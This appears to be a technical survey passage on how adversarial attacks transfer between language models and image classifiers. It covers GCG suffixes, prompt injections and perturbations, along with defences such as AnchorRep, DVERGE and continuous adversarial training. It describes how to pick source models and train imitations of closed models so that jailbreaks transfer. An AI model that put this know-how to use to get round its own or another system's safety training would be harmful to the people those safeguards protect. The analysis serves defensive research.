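A fairer test keeps the target model fixed and changes the source model. Suffixes from related and unrelated models alike worked on about 56 per cent of requests to Zephyr, another Mistral derivative. The clearest exception is Starling and OpenChat, whose representations are practically identical. Suffixes from Starling worked on 73 per cent of requests to OpenChat, compared with 28 to 57 per cent for suffixes from other models, and the result was similar in the reverse direction. Near-copies therefore share specific weaknesses, as they did with soft prompts and jailbreak images, but looser relationships between models seem to add little to transfer.

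Angell and colleagues found a clearer link with similarity, probably for two reasons. AUROC isn't affected by how easy the target is overall, and most of their 33 strategies used readable text, which could exploit the understanding of ordinary language that the similarity measure captures.

### One account for both fields

Demontis and colleagues' formula may help relate the results for image classifiers and chatbots. In the formula, the damage to the target depends on how sensitive the target is and how closely the attack directions for the two models match. Undefended image classifiers are all very sensitive, so the differences between them come mostly from how closely these directions match, which shared features make possible. Some chatbots resist nearly every suffix and others resist very few, so the target's sensitivity can hide the effect of matching directions.

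This also helps explain the asymmetric transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Llama 3.2 is the harder target, and a suffix strong enough to work on it may be more than strong enough for an easier one. Demontis and colleagues likewise chose image attacks that fool the source model with the highest possible confidence, because these transfer better than attacks that barely cross the decision boundary.

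The explanation for image classifiers doesn't apply literally to language models, because its formula describes small changes to a smooth loss, while swapping a token is a large jump. The shared weakness also differs. An image perturbation imitates patterns that are useful to any good classifier of those images, but no comparable constraint makes two language model developers build refusal in the same way.

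*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that models trained on different data, and even on different media, are converging on the same representation of the world. If so, we might expect attacks to transfer better as models grow. Success rates on newer chatbots have often fallen instead, but developers were also improving their defences, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis. A better test would be whether the strongest jailbreaks are increasingly the same across models as the models grow, whatever the overall success rates. Angell and colleagues found a tighter trend among the larger models they tested, which suggests that this is happening, but six models are too few to establish it.

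Whether models have converged also depends on the measure. According to *AnchorRep*, a linear formula can predict 98 per cent of the variation in Llama-2's activations from Mistral's, yet the two models score only 0.11 on the comparison of distances between prompts. Even if two models represented ordinary text identically, they might represent strings of nonsense differently, so convergence would probably help readable attacks most.

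## How training changes which attacks transfer

The classifiers in an image transfer study usually learned the same task from the same dataset, and a perturbation makes them fail at that task. Language models also share much of their training text, but a jailbreak has to overcome refusal training, which each developer does separately. That training therefore has a large effect on which suffixes work on a model.

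### Preference training and imitation

Meade and colleagues compared two ways of teaching refusal. In preference optimisation, the model trains on judgements of which answers are better, so it learns what to avoid as well as what to say. In what they call alignment by fine-tuning, the model only imitates examples of good answers. Six of their 13 open models had gone through preference optimisation for safety, two each from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families.

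They built GCG suffixes on three of the groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used. They measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies above the share for the bare request, to exclude harmful replies the model would have given without an attack. They also tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used to build them, which should have made success easier. Even so, the average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one of the Starling models. The suffixes had some effect on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B but failed on OpenChat-3.5, although none of these three models had preference training for safety.

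Suffixes built on the preference-trained models did not transfer consistently, but many of them also failed on their source models, so these failures are better evidence about GCG than about transfer. Suffixes built on Llama-2-13B raised that model's rate of harmful replies by an average of only four percentage points. Two of the three suffixes built on both sizes of Llama-2 together drew no harmful replies from either model.

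A model's answers to bare harmful requests are a poor guide to how it will respond when a suffix is added. Models that had learned to refuse by imitation rarely gave harmful replies to bare requests. Meade and colleagues trained one such model by taking the version of Llama-2-7B that had not yet learned to refuse and fine-tuning it on answers from the preference-trained version. Across five sets of harmful requests, this model gave harmful replies 0.2 per cent of the time, and the preference-trained version never did. Another model, whose training data included a few hundred examples of safe behaviour, gave harmful replies 2.1 per cent of the time. But GCG found working suffixes faster on the imitation-trained models than on the preference-trained ones, and suffixes from other models worked on them more often.

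The title of the paper's first version, from 2024, said that such suffixes "are not universal". A later version is retitled and claims only that they do not transfer consistently. That wording fits the evidence better, because most suffixes built on imitation-trained models also worked on new requests and so were universal in the usual sense of working on many inputs.

### What later attacks changed

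Later studies confirm that some preference-trained models are hard targets. In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests, no suffix from another model worked on Llama-2. On Gemma-7B, Xiao and colleagues' improved search succeeded only slightly more often than plain GCG.

But the finding that such models are extremely hard to jailbreak even directly partly reflected the limits of GCG. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks directly on Llama-3-8B, whose developer also used preference optimisation. GCG succeeded on 7 per cent of requests, while JSAA, which combines a readable template with a search over tokens, succeeded on 85 per cent.

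Preference optimisation doesn't always make a model resist suffixes either. Starling resisted them in the 2024 tests, but in *AnchorRep* many suffixes built on OpenChat worked on it. Zephyr's developers also used preference optimisation, mainly to make its answers more helpful, and suffixes from other models often worked on it. The behaviour that training rewards probably matters more than the training method. The six preference-trained models in the 2024 study also differed from the others in their developers and the amount of safety data used to train them, so the study can't isolate the effect of the method.

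Fine-tuning on refusals does sometimes help. Du and colleagues fine-tuned three models to refuse 100 harmful requests, then attacked them with AutoDAN, which evolves readable text by mutation and selection. The attack's success rate fell from 29 to 14 per cent on Llama-3-8B and from 49 to 20 per cent on Vicuna-13B, but was almost unchanged on Qwen-2.5-7B (61 per cent before and 62 after).

### From harder models to easier ones

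Attacks that work on a well-defended model tend to work on weaker ones, but attacks built on weaker models seldom work on well-defended ones. In the 2026 competition, injections that first worked on Claude Opus 4.5 transferred widely, but those from Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Claude models. Ball and colleagues found a similar pattern with suffixes, which transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse.

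This pattern could arise even if no two models shared a particular weakness. Suppose that attack strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that any attack stronger than 3 works on an easy model, but only those stronger than 8 work on a hard one. Every attack that works on the hard model then also works on the easy one, because testing on the hard model filters out the weak attacks. Only two sevenths (29 per cent) of the attacks that work on the easy model also work on the hard one.

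An automated search can widen the gap by stopping at its first success. When Hofer and colleagues had a language model write injections for Qwen3-4B, a generic message claiming authority often worked on the first attempt, so the search ended without trying anything better. GPT-5 mostly ignored such messages, and the injections that did work on it used the task the user had already set.

Du and colleagues' results let us keep the target model fixed and change the source, to see whether the source matters or only the target's weakness. They built suffixes on three models with Yang and colleagues' method, which adds a readable instruction, and tried them on seven others. The table gives success rates in per cent.

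| Target model | Built on Qwen-2.5-7B | Built on Llama-3-8B | Built on Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 89 | 38 | 81 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-7B | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen2-14B | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25 | 47 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Average, seven other models | 10.1 | 18.3 | 10.0 |

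Transfer depends on how weak the target is, since all three sets of suffixes did best on Yi, but it also depends on the source. Llama-3 was the hardest of the three source models to attack directly, yet its suffixes had the highest success rate, or tied for it, on five of the seven targets and were a close second on the other two.

Differences in overall strength can't explain every result in the table. Vicuna's suffixes succeeded more often than Qwen's on Yi (48 per cent against 25) but less often on Gemini (1 per cent against 22). If one set were stronger overall, it should have done at least as well on both targets, so some suffixes must exploit a weakness that only certain models share.

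The competition results suggest that the source model also affects transfer. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks from Qwen3 VL succeeded 1 per cent of the time and those from Opus at least 44 per cent. If success depended only on the target's weakness, the two rates would be similar. Participants' practice on other models may account for part of the gap.

Using a source model that is hard to attack helps only if the attacker finds an attack that works on it. That probably explains why the 2024 study found no advantage in building suffixes on preference-trained models, while later studies with stronger searches, or with thousands of suffixes to choose from, found one.

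### Image classifiers with a little robustness

Image researchers also get better attacks from source models that are somewhat harder to fool. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that targeted perturbations transfer much better when the attacker first trains the source classifier to resist very small perturbations. The explanation fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile features. A mildly robust classifier relies less on the most fragile patterns, so a perturbation has to change sturdier ones to fool it, and other classifiers are more likely to use those sturdier patterns. A very robust source would be less useful because the attacker might not be able to fool it within the pixel budget.

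The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much the source model's training can affect transfer. The table compares the momentum attack built on an ordinary ResNet-50 with three methods that alter the source model and, by default in the benchmark, also use momentum. The averages, in per cent, come from the benchmark's results for single models and defences.

| Source model | ResNet-50 | Average, seven unseen undefended models | Average, five defences |
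|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| MA, tuned to agree with a second classifier | 96.0 | 72.6 | 51.0 |
| AWT, tuned during the attack to smooth the loss | 98.6 | 80.9 | 60.5 |
| DRA, tuned to follow the data | 94.3 | 88.2 | 82.3 |

DRA fine-tunes the source so that its gradient matches how real pictures of each class are distributed. An attack that follows this gradient makes a picture less typical of its class instead of exploiting a quirk of ResNet-50. This is not adversarial training, so DRA supports the case for robust sources only indirectly. But it more than doubles the transfer rate to undefended classifiers, and on the five defences it does about as well as OPS, which averages 82.0 per cent there. The benchmark's overall averages, which include the source model, are 86.4 per cent for DRA and 91.2 per cent for OPS. Some of the successes on defended models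 are ordinary errors, as the results for the adversarially trained classifier suggested.

MA resembles an experiment by Angell and colleagues, who trained one language model to imitate another. In both cases, attacks transferred better after the source model had learned to answer more like another model. Angell and colleagues attacked the same model that the source had imitated, whereas MA also improves transfer to classifiers that played no part in the tuning.

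### Fine-tuned copies of the same model

Gupta and colleagues built soft prompts that kept working across fine-tuned variants of one Llama model. Du and colleagues found that suffixes built on an original model failed on its fine-tuned copy, but their fine-tuning was a defence designed to disrupt the search for suffixes.

The defence uses 100 rare tokens as traps for each model. During training, random suffixes containing a trap token were attached to harmful requests. The aim was to adjust the model so that a search like GCG would favour the trap tokens, but suffixes containing them would remain unlikely to produce a harmful answer. Training also included ordinary instructions to preserve the model's abilities. If a suffix succeeds anyway, a trap token in it can reveal that someone built it on the defended model. The training adds new weights equal to between 0.03 and 0.1 per cent of the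 model's parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Suffixes built on the original Qwen, Llama-3 and Vicuna models had a success rate of zero on the adapted copies, but Du and colleagues count only jailbreaks that escape tracing. When they ran the same attack directly on the adapted models, it produced harmful answers to 91 of 300 requests (30.3 per cent). All 91 prompts contained trap tokens, so the published success rate was again zero. This counting rule probably matters less for suffixes from the original models, because those models had no traps to attract the search and Du and colleagues class the suffixes as untraceable. But without the raw rates for that test, we can't be sure that every suffix failed.

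The contrast with soft prompts may have more to do with the purpose of the training than with its size. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary datasets, which did not teach the model to respond differently to an attack, and its internal representations hardly changed. Du and colleagues trained on harmful requests with suffixes. Ordinary performance changed little, with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, falling by 0.7 points for Llama-3, 1.5 for Qwen and 4.2 for Vicuna. A model can therefore behave much as before on normal questions and still resist suffixes that worked on the original model.

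It is less clear how well suffixes transfer after ordinary fine-tuning. The *AnchorRep* results for Mistral suggest that fine-tuning can remove most of the extra transfer between models with a common origin, though near-copies such as Starling and OpenChat remain vulnerable to each other's suffixes. Du and colleagues tested plain refusal training with attacks rerun on the tuned models, so their results can't show whether suffixes from the original models would still have worked.

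Their defence is also a counterexample to the idea that source models that are harder to attack produce better attacks. Suffixes built on the adapted Llama-3 averaged 9.1 per cent on the seven other models in the table above, half the rate for the original. The average also fell for Vicuna, from 10.0 to 6.0 per cent, but rose for Qwen, from 10.1 to 12.7 per cent, entirely because the rate on Yi jumped from 25 to 51 per cent. The traps make a model harder to attack by misleading the attacker's search, which does not push it towards more general weaknesses. A mildly robust image classifier, by contrast, still gives the attacker useful gradients, which point towards features that other classifiers share.

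### Larger models and reasoning training

The injection strings that Hofer and colleagues built on Qwen3-4B can be used to test, within one model family, whether larger models and models trained to reason at length before answering resist transferred suffixes better. Strings built for one pair of tasks succeeded almost as often on the 235-billion-parameter model as on the 32-billion-parameter one. For strings built for many pairs, the success rate was 29.6 per cent on the larger model, down from 36.0 per cent on the smaller.

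This is a weak test of size because the largest model is a mixture of experts. It has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion for each token, fewer than the 32-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters.

Strings built for one task pair show a more striking fall in success from the source model to the larger ones, but some of it probably comes from how Hofer and colleagues chose the pairs. They used pairs on which the attack worked on the source model, Qwen3-4B, which raised the success rate there. These strings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time on the chosen pairs, compared with 23.0 per cent over all 80, so some of the fall would probably have appeared on a different model of any size. Overfitting seems to account for some of the fall too, since strings built for many pairs kept about three quarters of their success on the 32-billion-parameter model, while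 those built for one pair kept two fifths.

Training a model to reason at length had at most a modest effect. On the version of the largest model trained this way, the rate was 2.7 percentage points lower for strings built for one task pair and 7.3 points lower for strings built for many. Each figure comes from 480 runs, so the differences amount to about 13 and 35 runs. The runs also repeat the same strings on only 20 task pairs, so the smaller difference could easily be chance.

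The strings almost never worked on GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. But they still succeeded more than a fifth of the time on the largest Qwen model with reasoning, so size and reasoning together can't explain the GPT-5 result.

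## Defences that make models fail on different inputs

If two models fail on different inputs, an attack built on one will fail on the other, even if both are easy to attack directly. Researchers have trained small image networks whose weaknesses barely overlap, but much of this protection is lost when the attacker builds the attack on a model trained the same way. AnchorRep, a defence for language models, blocks nearly all transferred adversarial suffixes, probably more by strengthening refusal than by giving the model different weaknesses.

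### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

Ordinary adversarial training uses the network being trained to generate its adversarial images. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found a flaw in the faster version, which uses a one-step attack. Training can reach a low error by making the network's gradient misleading, which weakens the attack but leaves the network vulnerable.

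They found that a one-step attack built on an Inception v3 classifier trained in this way gave that classifier an error rate of 26.6 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent on clean pictures. The same attack built on other networks gave higher error rates of about 35 to 36 per cent. When the attacker took a small random step before calculating the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8 per cent.

To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues made some of the attacked pictures using other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training can't affect. In each round of training, they replaced half of the pictures with versions attacked using either the current network or one of the fixed ones. They then tested the result with 20 attacks from networks not used in training. The table gives error rates, in per cent, for the larger classifier they trained, Inception ResNet v2.

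| Source of the attacked training pictures | Clean pictures | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 44.4 |
| The network itself | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| The network itself and two fixed networks | 20.2 | 27.0 |

After correction for ordinary errors, the worst attack turns about 31, 18 and 9 per cent of the correct answers into wrong ones. Variety in the training attacks contributes little to the defence's benefit. On Inception v3, adding a third fixed network lowered the worst error rate only from 34.0 to 33.4 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from using attacks that the network can't weaken during training.

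The defence came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a public competition in 2017, labelling 95.3 per cent of attacked pictures correctly. The researchers then released the network, so other teams could attack it directly. The eventual winner, which used a different method, also averaged 95.3 per cent but fell to 11.8 per cent on some attacks. An entry that randomly altered each picture before passing it to the released network labelled at least 53.6 per cent correctly under every attack.

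These results are weaker evidence about current attacks. The strongest transferred attacks in the original tests were one-step attacks, because the iterated attacks of the time transferred badly. Newer iterated methods such as MEF and OPS transfer far better. The theoretical guarantee also covers only future attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training. An attacker with full access to the network could still fool it easily with iterated attacks.

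### Ensembles with separate weaknesses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed *DVERGE* to make networks fail on different inputs. They trained several small networks together and averaged their predictions. The method builds on Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile features. If many faint patterns predict the label, different networks can rely on different ones.

Suppose the training set contains a picture of a ship, xₛ, with label yₛ, and a picture of a dog, x. Let hⱼ be the activations of network j at some layer. DVERGE first looks for a picture z that is within ε of the ship but that network j represents like the dog:

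zⱼ = the z that minimises ‖hⱼ(z) − hⱼ(x)‖², with |z − xₛ| ≤ ε for every pixel value.

To a person, zⱼ is still a ship, so the change contains only fragile patterns that network j associates with the dog. DVERGE then trains every other network i to label it a ship, by minimising

Σ L(fᵢ(zⱼ), yₛ), summed over all networks j other than i.

DVERGE trains its networks in turn, so each learns to ignore the patterns that mislead the others. Each network can still use some fragile patterns, whereas adversarial training pushes a network away from all of them, which lowers its accuracy on clean images.

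In an ensemble of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, only 3 to 6 per cent of the adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled another. With ADP, an earlier diversity method, the figure was 60 to 70 per cent. Keeping transfer low was harder with more networks. In one ensemble of five, trained with a larger ε, 79 per cent of the adversarial examples from one network fooled one of the others.

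Even if attacks rarely transfer between the networks in an ensemble, attacks made on outside models may still transfer to it. Yang and colleagues tested this separately. The table gives the percentage accuracy of eight-network ensembles under perturbations of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8 on the 255-point scale). For the transferred attacks, a picture counted as correct only if the ensemble labelled all 30 attacked versions of it correctly.

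| Training method | Clean pictures | Attacks from ordinary ensembles | Attacks from ensembles trained the same way | Attacks with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| GAL, an earlier diversity method | 92.4 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 79.4 | 74.9 | – | 48.9 |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0 | 76.8 | – | 40.8 |

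DVERGE keeps most of the ensemble's normal accuracy and withstands many attacks built using ordinary networks. But an attacker who knows the training method can train a similar ensemble without seeing the target's weights, and attacks built using that ensemble cut the target's accuracy from 65.0 to 32.0 per cent. An attacker who has the weights does even better, because a search over the whole ensemble can find perturbations that fool enough of the networks at once, even when their weaknesses differ.

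### Why different gradients are not enough

GAL trains the networks to have gradients that point in different directions, which should reduce transfer according to Demontis and colleagues' formula. *TRS* (2021) explains that this can fail because gradients that are perpendicular at the original picture can become more aligned a short distance away, especially if the loss curves sharply.

The paper derives an upper limit on the chance that a targeted attack fools two models at once:

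P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on clean pictures, and m is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's label on a clean picture. B is the largest gradient size, and S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients. β is the roughness, or how fast a gradient can change as the picture changes. The limit holds only when the denominator is positive.

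For example, let ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.1, m = 5, εB = 1.5 and βε² = 0.3. If the gradients are identical (S = 1), the limit is 0.1/1.7, or 5.9 per cent. Making them perpendicular (S = 0) lowers it only to 4.7 per cent. If the gradients stay perpendicular but the loss is rougher, with βε² = 1.5, the limit rises to 10.6 per cent, which is a weaker guarantee than identical gradients give on the smoother loss.

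The TRS training method adds two penalties for each pair of networks:

λₐ · |cos θ| + λ_b · max(‖∇L₁‖ + ‖∇L₂‖),

where θ is the angle between the gradients, and the maximum is over pictures close to the training picture. The absolute value matters because without it the best solution would be opposite gradients, which make the networks contradict each other. The second penalty keeps gradients small throughout the neighbourhood, which tends to make the loss smoother.

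The experiments support the need for both penalties. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained with only the angle penalty kept 56.1 per cent accuracy against a one-step attack of size 0.02, but its accuracy fell to zero against an iterated attack of size 0.01 by an attacker with full access to the ensemble. An ensemble trained with both penalties kept 50.5 per cent accuracy against the same iterated attack.

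*TRS* also retested the earlier methods. DVERGE scored 37.1 per cent under the same iterated attack, close to the 37.4 per cent that Yang and colleagues had reported for three networks, while ADP and GAL did much worse once the attacks ran for many steps. Under transferred attacks of size 0.06, TRS kept over 25 per cent accuracy and every other method tested kept less than 6 per cent, though DVERGE had reached 22.5 per cent with eight networks in its own tests. TRS networks are not robust in general, because an attack that limits the total change to the picture in a different way cut their accuracy to 0.1 per cent at its stronger setting.

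### Defending against the models attackers can download

Most attackers will probably build their attacks on a public model instead of training their own. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, therefore designed a defence against only these attacks, treating defence as a game between attacker and defender. They tested it against 24 public models and 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, it lost almost no accuracy on clean pictures and kept 62 per cent accuracy under the strongest transferred attack, compared with 36 per cent for the best adversarially trained classifier.

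The comparison favours PubDef because adversarial training is also meant to protect against attackers who have the model's weights. PubDef's assumption about the attacker is reasonable for many uses, but it excludes anyone who trains a private source model to resemble the target, and DVERGE's results suggest that this exclusion can matter.

### AnchorRep for language models

AnchorRep is based on the idea that suffixes transfer because language models represent harmful requests in similar ways. It compares the model being defended with an anchor, a second model whose weights stay fixed and which usually comes from a different family.

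1. Both models read the same harmful requests, 30 in all, without any attack added. The method records each model's activations at the last token, halfway through its layers.
2. For each model, it makes a table showing how similar the activations are for every pair of requests, and centres the table so that its rows and columns average zero.
3. It calculates CKA from the two tables, A and B, as Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²). This is the cosine between the tables, treated as two long lists of numbers.
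4. It trains a small set of added weights in the defended model to lower the CKA.

Lowering CKA alone damages the model's ordinary replies, so the full loss has up to five terms:

γ · CKA + α · refusal + β · coherence + ε · output + δ · examples.

The refusal term moves the model's activations on harmful requests towards its refusal direction. The coherence term keeps activations close to those of the original model, with five times as much weight on harmless and borderline requests as on harmful ones. The output term preserves the original next-token probabilities on harmless and borderline text. The last term, used for models that refuse weakly, trains directly on examples of refusals. The whole process takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

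*AnchorRep* tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 GCG attacks each, 100 from each of 20 source models. With its defence in place, the attacks succeeded at most 1.1 per cent of the time on any tested model, and never on Vicuna or Phi-3. The defence cut the rate on Mistral from 36 to 1.1 per cent.

However, only Mistral is a demanding test of the defence, because transferred suffixes had worked on no more than about 6 per cent of requests to the other four models before it was applied. On a second set of harmful requests, the success rate on Mistral fell from 11.8 to 2.0 per cent. It fell by only about one percentage point on the other four, judging by the reported average for all five models.

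The paper also includes its own retrained versions of four rival defences that alter a model's representations. The table compares them, with figures in per cent. "Garbled" is the share of incoherent replies to 1,320 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Defence | Llama-3: transfer | Llama-3: garbled | Mistral: transfer | Mistral: garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 0.0 | 77.1 | 1.0 | 22.1 |
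| RMU | 1.0 | 0.1 | 33.9 | 0.4 |
| RepBend | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| CRL | 0.1 | 28.4 | 1.8 | 33.6 |
| AnchorRep | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The garbled replies are a serious drawback, and a test that only counts refusals would miss them. But the requests were chosen to be borderline, so the rates overstate the damage to everyday use. On Llama-3, Circuit Breakers lowered the score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, by only 0.18 points. AnchorRep has drawbacks too. It made Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen refuse 4 to 6 percentage points more of the borderline requests. The defended models also sometimes answer a harmful request fluently but with invented, useless content.

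### Whether AnchorRep gives a model different weaknesses

The paper's results cast doubt on its explanation. When the researchers removed the CKA term on Mistral and kept the others, no transferred attack succeeded, but refusals of borderline requests rose by 32.4 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points with the full loss. So the other terms are enough to stop the transferred suffixes, and the CKA term mainly limits excessive refusal. Even that requires careful tuning, since refusals rose by 76.4 points with a quarter of the chosen CKA weight and by 49.0 points with double the chosen weight.

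The CKA measured on harmful requests with GCG suffixes attached supports the same conclusion. It was 0.353 with the full loss and 0.358 without the CKA term, so the term barely changed how much the model resembled its anchor on these inputs.

AnchorRep seems to make models harder to attack in general, rather than just moving their weaknesses elsewhere. GCG run directly on defended Mistral succeeded 36 percentage points less often than on the original. Across five attack methods and five models, direct attacks became less successful in 21 of 25 cases and more successful in none. If the defence had only moved the weaknesses, a new search on the defended model should have found them as easily as before.

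Some attacks still work fairly well. Attacks on the embeddings succeeded 40 to 88 per cent of the time on the two 14-billion-parameter models, although a user who can only send text can't carry them out. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which writes readable prompts, succeeded on 42 per cent of requests to Llama-3, down from 50 per cent without the defence, and did just as well on Mistral and Phi-3 as before.

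### Private weights, public relatives and mixed families

A company that deploys a model can also reduce transfer without retraining it, most simply by keeping the weights private. On undefended Mistral, GCG suffixes built on Mistral itself worked on 77 per cent of requests, while those built on the other 19 models worked on 23 to 47 per cent. Attackers without access to the weights would therefore have succeeded much less often, even on a weakly protected model.

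The protection is weaker against an attacker who trains an imitation on the model's harmless answers, as Angell and colleagues did. Most of the gain in similarity came early in training, so an attacker may need far fewer than the 52,000 answers they used. Limiting how many answers one customer can collect would slow such an attacker but would also affect legitimate heavy users.

A closed model is harder to attack if no closely related model is public. Near-copies tend to share specific weaknesses, as Starling and OpenChat did, so an attacker with a public relative may not need to train an imitation. When Angell and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model on a larger one's answers, the two models' similarity hardly changed, presumably because it was already about as high as imitation could make it. But imitation across model families raised similarity substantially. An attacker without a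 public relative can therefore still train an imitation, though this takes more work. Most of this evidence comes from open models, so the size of the effect for a closed commercial model is uncertain.

Using models from several families can make a system more or less secure, depending on how it combines them. Suppose an attack works on 20 per cent of requests to each of two models, and the models fail independently. If a harmful action needs both models to fail, for instance because one must approve what the other proposes, the attack succeeds 4 per cent of the time. If the attacker can send the request to both and needs only one to fail, as when a company gives its staff a choice of several assistants, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time.

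Real models don't fail independently, so the benefit of a second model is usually smaller than this. Models from different families can also share weaknesses. Suffixes from unrelated models worked on Mistral about as often as suffixes from related ones. An attacker who knows which families a system uses can also build one attack using several source models or imitate each model in turn. Angell and colleagues conclude that safeguards trained into a model's weights will remain vulnerable to attackers who imitate the model, and recommend separate classifiers that check inputs and outputs.

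### Plain-language attacks

The image defence DVERGE lost half of its accuracy when the source model was trained in the same way as the target, which suggests that researchers should also test language-model defences this way. AnchorRep's main test used 20 ordinary public models as sources. It was also tested with direct attacks, which partly make up for this because an attacker with the target's weights has more information than one with an imitation of the target.

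The central idea of DVERGE carries over less well to language models. Image classifiers can each rely on different faint patterns and still be right about 90 per cent of the time. Language models may be able to differ in a similar way in how they respond to optimised suffixes, because a model doesn't need to respond to nonsense in any particular way. But a readable injection relies on abilities that every chatbot needs, and developers can't give each model a different understanding of English without making some of them perform worse.

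PubDef's approach is also harder to apply to injection attacks. A defender can list the public image classifiers and the main attack methods, then train against the combinations, but a person writing an injection needs no public model and can change the wording or the pretext at will. The best injections in the 2026 competition worked on models from every developer.

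## Defences that filter inputs or harden a single model

A developer can also try to make one model resist attacks from any source, by training it on attacked inputs or by screening what it receives. Image and text defences differ, as the attacks do, because pixels can change slightly and tokens can't. Image defenders train models against small changes, prove guarantees about them and try to remove them. For text, the training takes more compute and the guarantees are narrower, but an optimised suffix usually looks so odd that a simple filter can detect it. Plain-language attacks look normal, and separate classifiers that check requests and replies have shown the most promising results against them.

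### Adversarial training on images

Adversarial training looks for the model weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to the picture x. The maximum is an attack on the current model, and the minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses projected gradient descent for the attack, which is essentially Kurakin and colleagues' iterated method.

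Although the worst δ depends on the weights, Danskin's theorem justifies holding δ fixed while adjusting them, if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Suppose the loss is (θ + δ)², where the weight θ is 2 and δ can range from −1 to 1. The worst δ is 1, and with δ held there, the slope of the loss in θ is 2(θ + δ) = 6. The worst-case loss near θ = 2 is (θ + 1)², and its slope at that point is also 6. On a real network the search only approximates the maximum, but the loss still fell consistently during training.

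A ten-step attack needs ten forward and ten backward passes per image, so training against it takes roughly ten times as long as usual, which is still feasible.

### Training language models on perturbed embeddings

For a language model, T(x) might contain every suffix of a given length, and one full GCG search can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. R2D2, a training method from 2024, runs only a few rounds of GCG per example, but each example still needs 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes.

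Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked the embeddings instead of the tokens. Let x be a harmful request, y a refusal, ŷ a harmful reply and E(x) the embeddings of the request. The attacker may add a change δᵢ of length at most ε to the embedding of each token, and chooses the changes that make ŷ most likely. Training then minimises

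average of [ −log p(y | E(x) + δ) + log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ) ] − average of log p(yᵤ | xᵤ).

The bracket rewards refusing under attack and penalises the harmful reply. The last term, computed on ordinary questions xᵤ and answers yᵤ, keeps the model from refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT. They set ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of the model's embeddings.

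Because embeddings can change smoothly, ten gradient steps are enough. One update took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 64 examples, while R2D2 took 1,567.8 seconds for a batch of 256, about 120 times longer per example.

Training a model to resist perturbed embeddings also protects it against text attacks to a large extent. CAT made all the models that Xhonneux and colleagues tested more robust on average against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies. A control run with the same kind of fine-tuning but no attacks brought no gain. The perturbed embeddings rarely match any real token, and soft prompts, which also act on embeddings, seldom transfer between models, but neither fact matters to a defender who attacks their own model.

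Fu and Wang (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They studied a simplified transformer that predicts a number from examples in its prompt, while an attacker alters the last few examples. They proved an upper limit on the model's error under attack, and this limit falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. The proof covers linear transformers solving linear regression problems, so it makes the effect plausible for chatbots but does not establish it.

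The protection is weaker against readable attacks. *MixAT* (2025) tested several training methods with 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The table gives the percentages for Zephyr-7B. PAP is the persuasion attack that transferred well in Xu and colleagues' tests. The "any attack" column counts a request if any of seven attempts worked, one of which was the request with no attack added. The last column gives the share of safe but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

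| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Any attack | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 0.0 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT (embeddings) | 5.0 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| PAP prompts only | 55.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT (PAP prompts and embeddings) | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |

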